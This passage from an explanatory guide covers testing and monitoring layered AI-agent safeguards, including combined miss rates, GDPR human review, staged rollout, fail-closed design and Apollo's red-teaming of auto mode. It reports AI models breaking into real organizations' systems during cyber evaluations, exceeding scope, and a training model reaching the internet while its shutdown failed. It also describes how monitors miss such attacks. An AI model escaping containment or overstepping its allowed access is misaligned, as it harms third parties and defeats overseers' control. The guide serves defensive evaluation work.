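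The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should therefore check the date for its own system in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk. It doesn't apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest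 the decision.

An automated decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if the employee reviewing it approves everything. Guidance from EU data protection authorities says that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a company can't avoid the rule with token human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

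Similarly, the UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, defines a decision as solely automated if no person has "meaningful" involvement in it. The UK allows more automated decisions than the EU, but a company that makes a significant one must tell the person affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

Refusing a $60 refund probably isn't significant enough to trigger Article 22 or its British counterpart. Reporting a customer to a shared fraud database might be, because other companies could then refuse to serve that person. The shop should first send such reports to an employee who can read the evidence, has time to consider it and can reject them without a manager's permission. It should also record how often employees reject a proposed report. If they approved all of the last 500, the shop will struggle to show that their involvement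 was meaningful unless it has tested them with reports it knows are wrong.

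## Testing the combined system and keeping it working

The refund shop may know how often its AI reviewer and its employees each miss a bad refund, but these figures don't show how many bad refunds get past both. The shop has to test the checks together and keep testing them as models, staff and attackers change.

### Why multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangerous cases. Multiplying the rates gives 1%, which is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the cases one check misses are no harder than average for the other. The general formula is:

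combined miss rate = first check's miss rate × share of those misses that the second check also misses

Some cases are hard for any reviewer, so the second factor is usually above 10%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bad refunds are easy to recognize and 100 are hard, perhaps because the customer tells a convincing story. Each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, or 100 in total. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both checks will miss about 67 of the hard cases.

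| How the errors overlap | Bad refunds that both checks miss, of 1,000 | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| Both checks struggle with the same hard cases | About 68 | 6.8% |
| Both checks miss exactly the same cases | 100 | 10% |

Anthropic's paid testers showed this kind of overlap, since they blocked a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed than of those it caught.

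Checks can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If the order record is wrong, a fixed rule and an AI reviewer that both use it will make the same mistake. A monitor can even repeat an error made by the agent it watches. Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of an incident in which a model had attacked real computers. The monitor missed the attack because it relied on the model's written reasoning and treated the computers as simulated.

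False blocks add up across layers. Two checks that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless actions will together stop between 1% and 2%.

When the shop measures this overlap on its past refunds, it should record every check's result, even when an earlier check has blocked the case.

### Five kinds of test

The first test uses harmless traffic, because users will switch off a system that stops too much ordinary work. The shop can run last month's valid refunds through the checks and count the blocks. If the checks stop 10 of 1,000, the actual rate of false blocks could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 blocks in 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

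Next, the shop should replay its real past failures. OpenAI did this with a few internal tasks in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, which a stricter judge might have rated as more severe. Past failures are realistic, but developers usually design new safeguards with them in mind, so catching them is weak evidence about failures that haven't happened yet.

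Synthetic dangerous cases can cover harms the shop has never seen. A tester can make one by taking a valid refund and changing one fact, such as the owner of the order or the amount already refunded. If the test includes the agent, it should also run with the checks off. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, gives a defense no credit for stopping an attack that fails without it. In 324 unprotected runs with malicious text, the agents proposed no unauthorized action, so Retinraj did not compare defenses. The shop can avoid this problem by sending the bad refund straight to the check instead of waiting for the agent to propose it.

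Testers should also compare the agent's report with the payment records. Retinraj re-examined 12 recorded runs. Ten seemed successful because the requested result existed, but only eight remained successful after counting harmful side effects.

The fourth test needs people who know how the defense works and change their approach when an attack fails. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, spent two weeks attacking auto mode this way, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate on real traffic.

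Finally, testers should deliberately break the checks. They can disconnect the order database, fill the disk that holds the log, or make the AI reviewer time out or return an unreadable answer. For each fault, they should find out whether the system blocked or allowed the action as intended, and whether anyone received an alert. Jing found four defects this way that a design review had missed.

A refund request that times out is worth testing separately. The refund may have failed or gone through, or it may still be in progress, so an agent that retries might pay twice, while one that gives up might leave the customer unpaid. In Retinraj's simulations, agents had to produce exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. When the original request had never taken effect, they recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs. They succeeded in all 576 after Retinraj explained that "exactly one" referred to the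 final result, not the number of attempts, and gave them a recovery procedure.

A unique key for each refund lets the payment provider recognize a repeated request. But Retinraj shows that the provider has to reserve the key while the original request is still in progress, or both payments can go through.

### How many dangerous cases to test

If a check has a true miss rate m, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence:

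highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Dangerous cases tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers. A single miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but Retinraj warns that scenarios built from shared templates are not. If the shop writes ten fraudulent claims and rewords each one 30 times, it has 300 cases but perhaps only ten separate tests. With no misses in ten tests, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. This limit also applies only to the kinds of danger in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

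The same numbers apply to the combined system. To support a claim that no more than 1% of bad refunds get past all the checks, the shop needs to test about 300 independent bad refunds and have at least one check catch each of them. Testing each check on 30 cases and multiplying the results would not support that claim.

### Trial runs and staged release

Before letting a new check block anything, the shop can run it in shadow mode, which means running it on live traffic and recording what it would have done. Cunningham and colleagues used shadow mode to measure how much traffic their new classifiers would refuse. The existing safeguards have to stay on during the test because the new check doesn't stop anything yet.

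A trial run gives good estimates of false blocks, delay and the number of cases that employees would have to review. It gives much less information about dangerous actions that the system misses. In the earlier example, only one of the 9,891 allowed actions was dangerous, so a random sample of a few hundred would almost certainly not include it. A trial run also can't show how the agent reacts to a block, because the agent never receives one.

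The shop can then turn on blocking for a random 5% of tickets and compare them with the rest. If this stage covers 500 actions and one in a thousand is dangerous, it will include 0.5 dangerous actions on average. That is enough actions to find crashes and widespread false blocks, but too few dangerous ones to measure the miss rate, so the shop has to test on known dangerous cases first. It should also decide in advance what would make it return to the previous stage, such as a false-block rate above 2% or any refund missing from the log.

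Anthropic released auto mode in stages too. When it became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans, Enterprise customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

The combined system needs another test after any change to the agent, the checks, their instructions or the available tools. A stronger reviewer model can make the system worse, as happened when Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge requests and Claude Code counted each refusal as a block. A new agent model can also change how often dangerous actions reach the checks. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

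Apollo's results are a reason to keep old test cases, because the improved version of auto mode missed some attacks that the earlier one had caught. The shop also needs new cases that the developers haven't seen. If it rents a model from another company, the model may change while its name stays the same, so the shop should run a small fixed set of cases every day.

### When a check gives no answer

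Whether to fail open or closed depends on the action. Failing closed costs less when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of dangerous actions during the outage, H is the average harm from one and B is the cost of stopping a harmless one. If one refund in a thousand is dangerous and the average loss is $200, the expected harm is 20 cents per refund. If the service can hold refunds and retry them automatically, a delay might cost 5 cents, so failing closed is cheaper. If an employee had to handle each held refund for 50 cents, failing open would look cheaper as long as fewer than about 0.25% of refunds were dangerous.

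The share of refunds that are fraudulent may rise sharply if an attacker can cause the outage. If one refund in ten were fraudulent during an attack, the expected harm would be $20 per refund. The shop should therefore not rely on the normal fraud rate when it chooses how to handle an outage.

| Action | If the check gives no answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Allow and record it | Nothing changes, and database permissions still protect other customers' orders |
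| Refund up to $200 | Hold and retry | The customer can wait |
| Send a reply that the agent wrote | Hold, and send a fixed acknowledgment | A leaked address can't be recalled |
| Refund $900 for an oven | Hold for an employee | The action needs a person's approval anyway |
| Freeze an account that someone seems to be emptying | Allow and alert an employee | A freeze is easy to reverse, and delay could be costly |

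The freeze is an exception because it reduces harm. A rule that blocked every action during an outage would also block the shop's emergency measures.

### What to monitor

A check that passed every test can still stop working later. The shop can follow seven measures, each of which points to different faults:

| Measure | Warning sign | Fault it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | A sudden fall | The check has stopped running, or actions are going around it |
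| Blocks | A sudden rise | A rule is out of date, or the reviewer model is refusing to answer |
| Overrides | Employees reverse most blocks | The check is too strict, or employees are dismissing correct warnings |
| Review times | Many approvals within a few seconds | Employees are approving without reading |
| Queue length | Growth from week to week | The check flags too much, or there are too few reviewers |
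| Planted cases caught | A falling share | Reviewers are losing attention, or a new kind of case is harder for them |
| Checks switched off | A rising share of users | The checks interrupt too often, and much of the work now has less protection |
| Gaps in the log | The payment provider lists refunds that the log doesn't | Records are disappearing, or some refunds bypass the service |

The number of blocks doesn't show how many were correct, so someone has to inspect a sample. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block by auto mode and takes this as evidence that the check is useful, but false blocks would produce the same figure.

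A low number of blocks is also hard to interpret. If a check normally blocks three refunds a day, it will block none about once every three weeks by chance alone. A planted bad refund that should always trigger the check would reveal a failure the same day. Some failures go undetected for much longer. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months.

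Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing training exercises for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged faulty exercises, but a person had to decide on each one, and new problems appeared faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty exercises in use for longer. Anthropic stopped changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems in that time.

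Users' settings can show that they are avoiding a check before any harm occurs. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with a rule letting some shell commands run unprompted was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company that tracked only its approval rate would have missed this trend, because a command that runs without a prompt doesn't count as an approval.

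To find gaps in the log, the shop needs a second record that neither the agent nor the refund service controls. Comparing the log with the payment provider's statement every night would reveal refunds missing from the log, including those that never went through the checks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case at Anthropic where agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources weren't monitored, so a better monitor wouldn't have helped.

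### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, a model had to break into a fictional computer system and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

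Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that protect its released models to measure what the models could do. It later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, nothing else stopped the models. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a group of runs that also had internet access. It found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing records for outside investigators in August.

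It then searched about 481 million records with a cascade. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. When it tried other safeguards on records of the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. The cyber classifiers in a released model would have blocked the three main incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two of them. Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents, so it tested them only on failures it already knew about.

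Anthropic now requires someone to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. It also added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It advises testing partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that might be false. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real.

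Verifying that a sandbox is sealed would not have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Tests that require internet access should also include a check on which targets the model may touch.

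### How long it takes to stop a system

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

In September a model in training reached the internet. *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) also reports this duration. Monitoring couldn't limit the harm without a working way to stop the run, so a company should test the whole sequence, from a planted alert to the moment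 the system stops.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also fails closed, so model output stops if the system itself goes down. This protects against the kind of failure that occurred in September, but an outage will also interrupt harmless research.

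The 35 seconds begin when staff decide to halt the system, not when the harmful action occurs. If an alert takes 15 minutes and staff need another 30 to decide, the system will run for more than 45 minutes, and the halt will take up about 1% of that time. Faster detection and clear authority to stop a job could save much more time than a faster halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes measures that don't wait for an alert. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

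### An outside view of Anthropic's monitoring

In October 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

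After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this judgment only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, so it doesn't provide a measured miss rate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

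Customers usually have only the public evidence. A company that buys a safeguard should ask the vendor for examples of failures as well as average error rates, and should test the safeguard on dangerous cases that the vendor hasn't seen.
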